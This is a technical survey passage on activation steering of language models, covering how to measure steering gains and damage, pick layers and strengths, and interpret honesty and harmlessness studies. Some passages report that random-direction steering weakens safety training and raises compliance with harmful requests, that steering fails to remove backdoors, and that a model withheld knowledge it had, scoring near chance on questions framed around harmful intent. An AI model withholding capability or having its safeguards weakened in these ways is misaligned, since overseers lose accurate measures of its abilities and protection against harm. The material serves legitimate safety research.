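Steering can produce an average gain even when it backfires on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined this in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They built vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition and applied each at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the model's score for the answer that showed the target behaviour, minus its score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line through the seven differences and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour.

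Slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. If 60% of a dataset's questions have a slope of +3 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is still +1.4, which looks like a success. Random sampling of text cannot explain the negative slopes, because the slopes come directly from the model's scores. Some negative slopes may have no visible effect, though, since a score can move the wrong way without changing the model's answer.

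Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled or worded, rather than from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B stood for the target answer, so that the vector would not encode a letter. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the target was A and others when it was B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

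Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering vectors tended to transfer less well when the added instructions had already changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This relationship was weak, but it is a concern for honesty steering, whose main purpose is to correct a model that has started behaving unusually.

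A steering result should include the share of inputs that got worse as well as the average change. Measuring that share on sampled text requires several replies per prompt in each condition, because a single lower rating may be due to chance.

### Results that depend on the test format

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that common tests overstate how well steering works. In one example, they told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, then steered it toward corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. When they asked whether it authorised a more formal tone and listed the options "Yes" and "No", it chose "Yes". When they removed only the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

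Looking only at the generated text can also understate the effect of steering. The same researchers steered the model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. It chose the later car, but at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words was myopic.

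The proposed test uses 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour, each paired with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it. It measures how steering changes the likelihood of each continuation, focusing on prompts where the unsteered model has the weakest preference for the target behaviour. On the 25% of continuations with the weakest preference, Inference-Time Intervention raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. The myopia vector lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 but also lowered the myopic ones by 0.02. Measuring only the difference between the two would show a gain of 0.03, even though the vector made both less likely.

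The test used continuations written by GPT-4, and Llama 2 might never produce anything like them. It also had only 50 prompts and no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence of an effect. The corrigibility example is a better reason to test steering in the format in which people will use it.

### Exams and written answers

Measuring safety gains doesn't show whether a steered model still works. Herbster and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation covered 17 safety datasets without checking whether the steered text was coherent. The usual first check for damage is MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects. The evaluator normally takes the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

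This procedure can miss damage completely. A model predicts the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt. If the operator steers only the generated tokens and the evaluator reads only the probabilities for that first token, steering cannot affect the score. An exam can measure damage only if the operator steers the positions that determine the answer.

Errors also can't build up in a one-letter answer. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of derailing a reply for good, it would spoil about 1% of one-letter answers but 95% of 300-token replies. Real models often recover from a bad token, so the difference is usually smaller, but long replies are still spoiled more often.

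*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The researchers tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a certain trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention removed the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. Larger models may tolerate steering better, but an MMLU score alone would not be enough to show this.

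A model can also score lower on a multiple-choice test because it is withholding knowledge, not because it has lost it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Steering against one internal feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge but was not using it to answer. These preliminary results suggest that harmlessness steering could lower an exam score in the same way. Losses concentrated in subjects such as virology and computer security would suggest withholding, while similar losses in every subject would suggest general damage.

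Open-ended tests cover what exams leave out. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions on writing, reasoning, coding and other skills, and a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. Its judge compares the model's reply to each with a reference model's reply, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Judge models tend to rate longer replies higher, so a later version of AlpacaEval adjusts for length. Neither test is designed to detect over-refusal or false confessions, and a lower score on either doesn't show what went wrong.

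A coherence score measures only the quality of the writing, and what counts as quality depends on the judge's instructions. Herbster and colleagues ask the judge to rate fluency, structure and grammaticality. A well-written reply to a different question could therefore get full marks, so relevance needs a separate rating. To check their rating scale, they also have the judge compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and convert the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Elo ratings can identify the steering strength that produces the best replies, but not whether those replies are good enough.

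Some researchers also measure how similar steered replies are to those of the aligned baseline, by converting both into vectors that represent their meaning. Low similarity can reveal replies that have drifted off topic. But this measure also penalises a good answer that takes a different approach, and the score may barely fall when an otherwise similar reply contains one wrong number.

### Repetition and length

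Simple counts are more reliable than a judge for detecting the repetitive text that strong steering produces. The usual count uses 4-grams, which are sequences of four tokens or words. Herbster and colleagues measure repetition across a conversation as the share of distinct 4-grams in the latest reply that appeared in any earlier reply. Suppose a model first writes "I am sorry that I missed the flaw" and, in a later reply, "I am sorry that the report was late". The later sentence contains five 4-grams, and one of them, "I am sorry that", also appears in the first sentence, so repetition is 20%.

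This measure uses distinct sequences, so a reply that repeats one new phrase 50 times adds that phrase only once. Detecting loops within a reply requires a separate count of its duplicate sequences.

Neither count includes paraphrases, so Herbster and colleagues measure sentence reuse, the share of sentences that closely match the meaning of a sentence from an earlier turn. They convert sentences into vectors with the SBERT model and count a match when the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, exceeds 0.8. This measure can also include harmless repetition, since an honest model should give the same answer when a user asks the same question twice.

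Repetition across turns rises as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to match. The right baseline for a steered reply in turn five is therefore an unsteered reply in turn five, not the conversation's first reply.

Response length is the easiest property to measure, and it helps to interpret the other measures. Very short replies may score higher on coherence because they leave little room for errors, while judges can prefer long replies that are no better. An operator should report the typical length and the share of replies that reached the maximum, since a looping model often continues until it reaches that limit. A change in length is not damage in itself, because an honest account of a mistake may take more words than a denial.

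### Two uses of perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens) / n)

If a model gave every token a probability of 25%, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Studies of steering use perplexity for two measurements, and one can rise while the other falls.

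One method measures the steered model's perplexity on reference text, such as web pages or conversations written by people. Higher perplexity means that steering has made the model worse at predicting that text. Taimeskhanov measured cross-entropy on web text this way. The model never reads its own output, so this method cannot show what happens when it has to continue from its own mistakes.

An increase in perplexity may be partly intended. For example, steering a model away from misconceptions may raise its perplexity on web text that repeats them. To separate this effect from damage, an operator can measure perplexity on neutral text, such as bicycle repair instructions, and report the results for text that shows the unwanted behaviour separately.

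In the other measurement, the unsteered model scores text generated by the steered model. Herbster and colleagues do this with the aligned system prompt in place and report cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. A high value means the unsteered model would be unlikely to produce that reply under the aligned prompt.

A low perplexity can be misleading because looping text is easy to predict. For example, in a reply of 100 tokens, the first ten might each have a probability of 10% and the other 90 might repeat them. Once the pattern is clear, the unsteered model may give each repeated token a probability of 95%. The average surprise is then (10 × 2.30 + 90 × 0.05)/100, or about 0.28, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.3. A useful reply whose tokens have a typical probability of 40% has a perplexity of 2.5, so the loop gets the better score. Values well below those of normal replies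 are therefore a warning sign, as high values are, and perplexity should always be reported with a count of repeated sequences. Perplexity cannot replace a coherence score, because fluency losses did not predict the collapse of coherence in persona steering.

### Sampling error and chance

A small test can make steering look harmless simply because it is too noisy to show the damage. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

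margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 questions, 2.8 points with 1,000 and 0.8 points with MMLU's 14,000. A drop from 70% to 67% on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence that steering reduced accuracy.

A paired comparison gets more out of the same questions. The evaluator gives the steered and unsteered models identical questions and looks at which answers changed. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 questions:

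| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right without steering | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong without steering | 30 | 270 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be 4.1 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. With pairing, only the 80 questions whose answers changed contribute to the noise. Writing b for the 50 losses and c for the 30 gains, the margin is:

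margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 1.7 points, so the 2-point drop is probably real. The table also shows that steering changed whether the model was right on 8% of the questions, which can't be seen from the net 2-point drop alone.

Failing to find a statistically significant loss does not show that steering is safe. An operator should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then use enough questions to rule out a larger one. If steering changes 8% of outcomes, as in this example, it takes about 3,100 paired questions to get a margin of error of one percentage point.

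Honesty tests are usually smaller and therefore noisier. If judge ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over Herbster and colleagues' 112 scenarios has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If the baselines are 60 points apart, the share of the gap closed is then uncertain by about 9 percentage points, before counting any uncertainty in the baselines. Turns from the same conversation also resemble one another, so the evaluator should treat Herbster and colleagues' 20 five-turn honesty conversations as 20 observations, not 100.

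Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for the 25% that guessing earns on four-option questions. The share of the original skill that survives is:

(steered accuracy − 25%) / (unsteered accuracy − 25%)

On a four-option test, where guessing scores about 25%, a fall from 70% to 61% cuts the model's margin above chance from 45 points to 36. The model has lost 20% of its measurable skill, although its raw score fell by only 13%. This correction for chance assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options when it no longer knows the answer. A model steered into always answering "A" would also score about 25%, even if it still knew the answers. Counting how often the model picks each letter shows whether this has happened.

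### A control with random vectors

Adding any large enough vector disturbs a model, so some of the measured change may have nothing to do with honesty or harmlessness. To measure this, an operator can draw vectors in random directions, scale them to the same length as the steering vector, add them at the same layer and tokens, and repeat every test of gain and damage. If the random vectors lower the MMLU score by one point and the honesty vector lowers it by six, about five points of the drop come from the honesty vector's direction.

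Measuring the gain also requires a comparison with random directions. *Ghost Hunt* tested a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, which are models with hidden harmful behaviour. Harabor and colleagues report that steering along it worked no better against the backdoors than steering in random directions. Without that comparison, any backdoor it disrupted could have been mistaken for evidence that the direction captured something relevant. Steering in random directions can also weaken safety training. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that it could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

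One random vector is not enough for comparison, because its effect may be unusual. A steering vector no different from 19 random ones would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gain, so a larger gain than all 19 produce is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Random directions may be too easy a comparison. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may largely miss the directions the model uses most. A stricter control keeps the contrasting examples but swaps the honest and dishonest labels in a random half of the pairs. The operator then recomputes the difference of means and rescales it to the original length. The resulting vector comes from the same text as the real one but no longer consistently separates honest from dishonest answers.

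## How to choose the layer, the tokens and the strength

The operating point is the combination of layer, token positions and strength that an operator chooses. Nobody can yet calculate a good one in advance, so operators search by trial and error. Steering can fail because it is too weak or too strong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts from using emojis to adopting a persona. A judge model sorted the replies into those that lacked the concept, those that showed it while still answering the prompt (successes), and those too damaged to answer. As strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell. Across all the strengths they tried, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

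### The search, step by step

1. Test about every fourth layer, at two or three strengths each.
2. At the most promising layers, test a full range of strengths.
3. Discard every setting that falls below a minimum score, or floor, for coherence or on a capability benchmark. Set the floor before looking at any results.
4. From the settings that remain, take the one with the largest effect on the target behaviour.
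5. Test that setting again on prompts that played no part in the search.

Here are made-up results for three layers. Each cell gives an honesty score and then a coherence score, both out of 100:

| | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | 28, 94 | 37, 93 | 45, 90 | 52, 78 |
| Layer 32 | 35, 94 | 58, 92 | 72, 87 | 81, 52 |
| Layer 40 | 31, 94 | 49, 93 | 61, 91 | 70, 84 |

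Requiring a coherence score of at least 85 rules out every setting at strength 4, including the one with the highest honesty score. The best remaining setting is layer 32 at strength 3.

Step 3 has to come before step 4 because damaged text can score well on the target behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that strong steering often produced nonsense, which a judge could count as successful steering toward hallucination.

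Researchers set the minimum output quality for a steering setting in different ways. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) requires an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. It tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searches around the best one in steps of 0.1. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. Hundia and colleagues keep a setting only if more than 28 of 32 replies score at least 1 on a fluency scale from 0 to 2. Counting acceptable replies is safer than averaging scores, because a setting can reach an acceptable average even when many replies are incoherent. If 80% of replies score 93 for coherence and the other 20% score 3, the average is 75, which meets the first paper's minimum.

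An operator can save time by first finding the upper limit on strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest raising the strength until the model clearly degenerates, then searching only below that point. An operator can check for degeneration with a handful of unrelated prompts, since the output of a badly over-steered model hardly depends on the prompt.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the strength that produces a chosen level of coherence. The search starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If coherence is above the target, it continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten tests narrow the range to a width of about 0.01. Researchers can use this search to compare two steering methods at equal coherence, so that neither looks better merely because its developer chose a higher strength. The search can go wrong if coherence doesn't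 fall steadily as strength rises.

### Why the final test needs new prompts

The best score in a search over settings is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings would all score 60 for honesty on an unlimited number of prompts, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 69 on average, so reporting it would overstate honesty by about nine points. If every setting is tested on the same prompts, the errors are partly shared, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

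A setting with too little coherence can also pass the floor by chance. Suppose a setting's true coherence is 70, the floor is 75 and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. With five replies per setting, the number of questions that *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* uses in its coarse search, the setting passes 29% of the time. With 50 replies, it passes 4% of the time. Choosing the strongest setting that passes makes this mistake more likely, because the strongest settings are closest to the floor.

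Hundia and colleagues avoid both problems by splitting their data three ways. For multiple-choice questions, they use 300 examples to build the vector, 50 to choose the layer and strength, and 50 to report the result. For written answers, they use 128, 32 and 32. If the chosen setting fails its final test, the operator should lower the strength and test again on new prompts, since the old ones have now influenced the choice.

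### Middle layers, and what goes wrong at the ends

Steering usually works best at the middle layers. Herbster and colleagues found this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the earliest and latest layers responded poorly. This is likely because a model needs several layers to get from the words of a passage to its meaning, so a vector from an early layer may capture the wording of the honest and dishonest examples more than honesty itself. A change made at an early layer also passes through almost the whole model, and each layer can distort it further.

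By the model's last few layers, its output is largely determined. A steering vector added there has few layers left in which to change the answer, so it mostly raises or lowers the scores of particular words. For example, steering toward honesty might add an apology to a reply that still hides a mistake.

Experiments support parts of this explanation. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues got off-concept tokens when they steered at early layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined how strongly each layer reacts to small disturbances in general. Steering at the most sensitive layers had almost no effect on the intended behaviour. The paper attributes 10% to 27% of steering failures to this instability, and one remedy it suggests is trying an adjacent layer.

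Activation norms vary between layers, so a layer can look poor only because it was tested at the wrong strength. The coarse sweep therefore needs more than one strength per layer.

There is a cheaper way to shortlist layers. Hundia and colleagues use the discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

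P⁺ is the set of positions along the vector for examples that show the behaviour, and P⁻ is the set for examples that do not. If the two means are 5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2.5. Calculating d′ requires only the activations used to compute the vector, so there is no need to generate steered replies.

The experiments covered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. A full sweep tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 settings, while a search of only the three layers with the highest d′ tested 15. On multiple-choice questions, the three-layer search recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's improvement. On written answers it recovered 100%, provided that the vector came from activations averaged over the whole response. It did worse in some cases. When steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a survival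 instinct, for example, the best of the three layers scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the full sweep reached 0.76.

*Representation Engineering* found that separation is a poor guide for comparing different ways of building a vector. It seems to work better for comparing layers when the method stays the same. It also doesn't measure coherence, so the operator still has to test a range of strengths and apply the floor.

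### Which tokens to use

An operator chooses tokens twice, first when recording activations for the vector and again when adding it. For recording, Hundia and colleagues compared activations from the last prompt token, from the last response token, and averaged over all response tokens. The last response token generally gave the weakest steering. The average did well for most behaviours, but the last prompt token did better for survival instinct. In Qwen3.5-9B it scored 0.99, against 0.45 for the average. Both the average and the last prompt token are therefore worth testing.

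Many researchers add the vector at every token of the response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the prompt. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) steers the prompt and the first three tokens of the response in its main experiments. Steering the prompt can have a lasting effect because every later token attends to the prompt. Steering fewer response tokens creates fewer chances to disrupt the output, but the behaviour may fade in a long reply, which a test with short answers would miss.

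### One layer or several

Steering several layers at once often has the same effect as steering one layer more strongly. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so adding similar vectors at five neighbouring layers, each at strength 1, adds up to a total strength of about 5. The vectors also overlap, because the difference between honest and dishonest activations at layer 24 already includes what layers 20 to 23 contributed. Adding the full difference at every layer counts those contributions repeatedly. An operator who goes from one layer to five should start at about a fifth of the original strength at each layer.

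*AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that process both images and text, first compares layers by how much behaviour differs between strengths of +1 and −1. On that basis, it uses layer 21 for steering at one layer and layers 20 to 24 for steering at five, then tunes the strength separately for each case. The layers need not be adjacent. *TopoSteer* (2026), for example, scores each layer from the geometry of its activations, without any steered trial runs, and steers at the highest-scoring ones. A single layer is still the easier place to start, because the source of any damage is clearer.

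### The whole residual stream or a few attention heads

The residual stream also carries everything else the model is processing, so *Steering at the Source* tests whether steering a smaller part of the model does less damage. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. Each vector is the average difference between replies under system prompts that ask for the persona and replies under neutral ones. GPT-4.1-mini rated steered replies to new questions for the trait and for coherence, each from 0 to 100. In pairs of replies with clearly different coherence scores, human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 92% of the time.

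The researchers first steered the residual stream at layer 20 in Qwen (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 in Llama. An earlier study had selected these layers by testing every fourth one. For all six personas in both models, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to an extreme persona taking the model further from the kind of text it normally produces.

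Other measures often did not reflect the collapse in coherence. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies were incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. The perplexity of the steered replies under the unsteered model only partly tracked coherence. In Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster under amplification. In Llama, it tracked coherence more closely.

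The researchers compared each persona's vector across layers to find where the personas arise. The vector's direction changed sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant. There, the same three heads contributed most to the vectors for nearly every persona. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of such heads in Qwen, the model largely stopped following prompts that asked for a persona, while its coherence and MMLU scores held steady.

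They then steered only the three heads and compared this with steering the residual stream or the whole attention output. For each option, they calculated the average trait score it could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or higher. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream just after attention and 17.8 for steering it after the feed-forward network. Across six personas and two directions, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

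The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. For these traits, steering the heads also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did.

The results are a good reason to try selected heads to suppress a trait such as sycophancy. They are weaker evidence that this would work for honesty, which was not among the personas and may depend less on style. *Inference-Time Intervention* used 48 heads for truthfulness, so three may not be enough. The heads may also be harder to find in larger models, since the important ones were spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

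### How suddenly coherence can fail

Cao and colleagues measured coherence at several strengths in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. They steered layers 0 to 15 together, with vectors that pushed the model toward misbehaviour instead of away from it. They used 313 prompts and counted a reply as coherent if a judge gave it more than 50 out of 100:

| Strength | Coherent replies | Average coherence |
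|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4 |

Steering 16 layers at once probably made the fall steeper, because each extra unit of strength applied to all of them. In a separate test, the same researchers steered only layers 22 to 25, with a vector derived from ordinary, secure code. At strength 3, all 313 replies stayed coherent. The vector and the layers both differed, so we can't tell which of them kept the replies coherent. But a strength that is safe in one setup is a poor guide to what is safe in another.

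A vector that restores honesty may do less harm than one that induces misbehaviour, but sudden failure also occurs outside this experiment. At most of the settings Hundia and colleagues examined, either very few replies or a large majority were broken. Fan and colleagues found that steering went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range of strengths for some concepts, while others had a wide usable range.

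If one strength passes the floor and the next fails badly, the operator should test values in between. The operator should also choose a strength somewhat below the highest one that passes, because the best strength varies by prompt and some users' prompts will fail at lower strengths than the test prompts did.

### Signs of too much strength

As strength increases, replies tend to get longer, then drift off topic, then repeat themselves, and finally turn into word salad. The evidence for this order comes mainly from sample replies, and is weakest for the increase in length. In *Steering at the Source*, a reply from Qwen with the "loser" persona grew from about 70 words without steering to about 105 at strength 1 and more than 200 at strength 2.5. Its coherence score fell from 89.5 to 70.8 and then 37.1. Replies with the humorous persona did not grow steadily.

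The later signs are clear in the humorous replies to a question about recycling. The system prompt already asked for humour, and steering amplified it further:

| Strength | Humour score | Coherence score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | A joking but usable list of what to do with bottles, paper and batteries |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Still a list, but it wanders off to film actors |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Starts with recycling, then repeats "like" and "no" |
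| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Broken phrases almost from the start |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Word salad |

At strength 1.5 the reply had become useless, but its humour score was almost as high as without steering. An operator who looked only at that score would notice the problem far too late.

Steering can distort a reply without changing its topic. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model to follow a rule about tense. At a strength of +5, some replies avoided the past tense by using the future instead of the present, which passed the automatic check but distorted their meaning. Unusual formatting is another warning sign of incoherence. Human raters in *Steering at the Source* noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas.

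The last two signs vary by model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two strengths, one ten times the other. At the higher strength, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B repeated the same words, and the perplexity of its text fell from 60.5 to 19.6. Llama-3.2 produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 1,870, and Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese.

Theory predicts that next-token probabilities become fixed at extreme steering strength, which fits both repetition and word salad. The model repeats one token if that token has most of the probability, and produces word salad if the probability is spread over many tokens.

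Severe damage can often be detected within the first few tokens of a reply. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on how steering had changed the activations up to that point, and it recognised 87% to 93% of the replies that would end up too damaged to answer the prompt. They also used it to choose which strengths to test in full. For difference-of-means vectors, this method found a working strength about 98% as often as testing every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. The classifier was less reliable at telling successful steering from steering that was too weak, so the strength it selects still needs a final test.

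## What studies of honesty, harmlessness and moral steering measured

The studies report effects ranging from no loss to a drop of about eight points on MMLU, and in one early experiment steering doubled a model's perplexity on web text. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models, vectors and steering strengths. Much of the variation also comes from differences in what the researchers chose to measure.

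Five studies give enough detail to compare. *Inference-Time Intervention* steers toward truthful answers. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains vectors by gradient descent for personas such as power-seeking, and for truthfulness and refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) applies Contrastive Activation Addition to traits such as short-sightedness and self-awareness. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) steers models toward saying when a hint influenced them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses steering to change how much the details of a moral dilemma affect a model's choice.

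Benchmark changes are in percentage points, and a dash means the study gives no figure. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Study | Model | Vector | Layer | Strength | Gain | Benchmark change | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Truthfulness | 48 attention heads | 15 | True answers 32% → 49% | MMLU +4.5 | Perplexity on web text up 38% |
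| *Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023 | Vicuna | Truthfulness | 48 attention heads | 15 | True answers 56% → 89% | – | Perplexity on web text up 108% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Four personas | 15 | ±1 | Power-seeking 1.7 → 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 | MMLU −0.5 to +0.1 | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Three traits | 14 | ±1.5 | – | MMLU −8.5 to −3.6, TriviaQA −3.7 to −0.7 | Under 5% incomprehensible replies in nearly all tests |
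| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | Three traits | 19 to 46 | ±1.5 | – | MMLU −3.2 to +12.3, TriviaQA 0 | Under 5% incomprehensible replies in nearly all tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma-3 12B | Admitting a hint | 10 for MMLU | 5 | Admissions 62% → 89% | MMLU −7 | Broken replies up 4 to 5 points on GPQA |
| Sauter and Schirmer, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sensitivity to moral context | One between 13 and 22 | −5 to 5 | About 2 points per unit of strength | MMLU down 1.1 to 3.1 at worst | – |

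The results from 2023 and 2024 are outdated. Without steering, LLaMA-7B scored 35.7% on MMLU, about 11 points above guessing, so it had little measurable skill to lose. The 2026 studies use better models, but the largest has 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current systems.

### Truthfulness and ordinary text

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, stronger steering makes the model give more true answers but also more replies of "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as true. The paper's main score therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. This product rises and then falls as steering gets stronger.

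Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative ones. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the informative share fell only from 99% to 98%, while the share of true answers rose from 33% to 67%. In Vicuna, the informative share fell from 93% to 84%, so up to nine of the 33 points it gained in truthfulness may come from uninformative answers.

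The researchers also measured cross-entropy on web text. It rose from 2.56 to 2.92 in Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 in Vicuna. They call such increases relatively low, but they raise perplexity by 43% and 108%. The steered models should predict misconceptions less well, but misconceptions probably make up too little of the web to explain why Vicuna's perplexity doubled.

Most of this cost seems to come from the truthful direction. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference of means at a strength of 20 raised cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.41. Random directions at the same strength raised it only to 2.19, and they added less than one point to the main score. The comparison is not exact, because the strength multiplies the standard deviation of activations along each direction, so the truthful shift was also larger if activations vary more along that direction.

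The choice of where to steer made a larger difference. The researchers normally steer the 48 heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. In one experiment they instead steered the same number of individual values, chosen from across all the heads. This version gave more true answers, 55% against 45%, but was worse overall. Its cross-entropy reached 4.01, which means its perplexity was more than six times the original, and only about 71% of its answers were informative.

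Knowledge benchmarks did not reveal this damage. LLaMA-7B, steered with the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU and also improved on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The paper suggests that the MMLU score rose because the benchmark's questions resemble TruthfulQA's in form.

Later studies also found that steering can make text worse. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) compared several concepts using a score that combines how well steering elicits a concept with how much it reduces fluency. Truthfulness was easier to steer than humour or appropriateness. Steering also raised perplexity on well-written conversations between people and assistants, where misconceptions are even less likely to explain the increase. With Contrastive Activation Addition, large multipliers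 lowered the quality of open-ended answers, as rated by both GPT-4 and people.

### Exam scores that barely move

Cao and colleagues (2024) found that steering caused almost no loss on MMLU. They trained each vector on pairs of responses, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite, so that adding the vector makes the first response more likely relative to the second and subtracting it does the reverse. At strengths of +1 and −1, Llama 2's MMLU score stayed within 0.5 points of its unsteered value, and Mistral 7B's within 1.2 points.

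This result provides little evidence about honesty or harmlessness steering. The researchers ran MMLU on four persona vectors, which they presumed to be unrelated to knowledge. They did not run it on their truthfulness vector, which substantially improved TruthfulQA scores, or on the vector they used against harmful requests. With 1,710 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. They ran MMLU only at a strength of 1, although their sample replies show much stronger persona effects at a strength of 2.

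Li and colleagues report that the largest change in accuracy is "typically below 5%" and conclude that steering preserves general capabilities. Their own figures support this only in part. They tested six models on MMLU and TriviaQA, with three vectors at strengths of −1.5 and +1.5. Here are the MMLU results:

| Model | Without steering | Lowest with steering | Highest with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
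| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6 | 51.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 | 58.4 |
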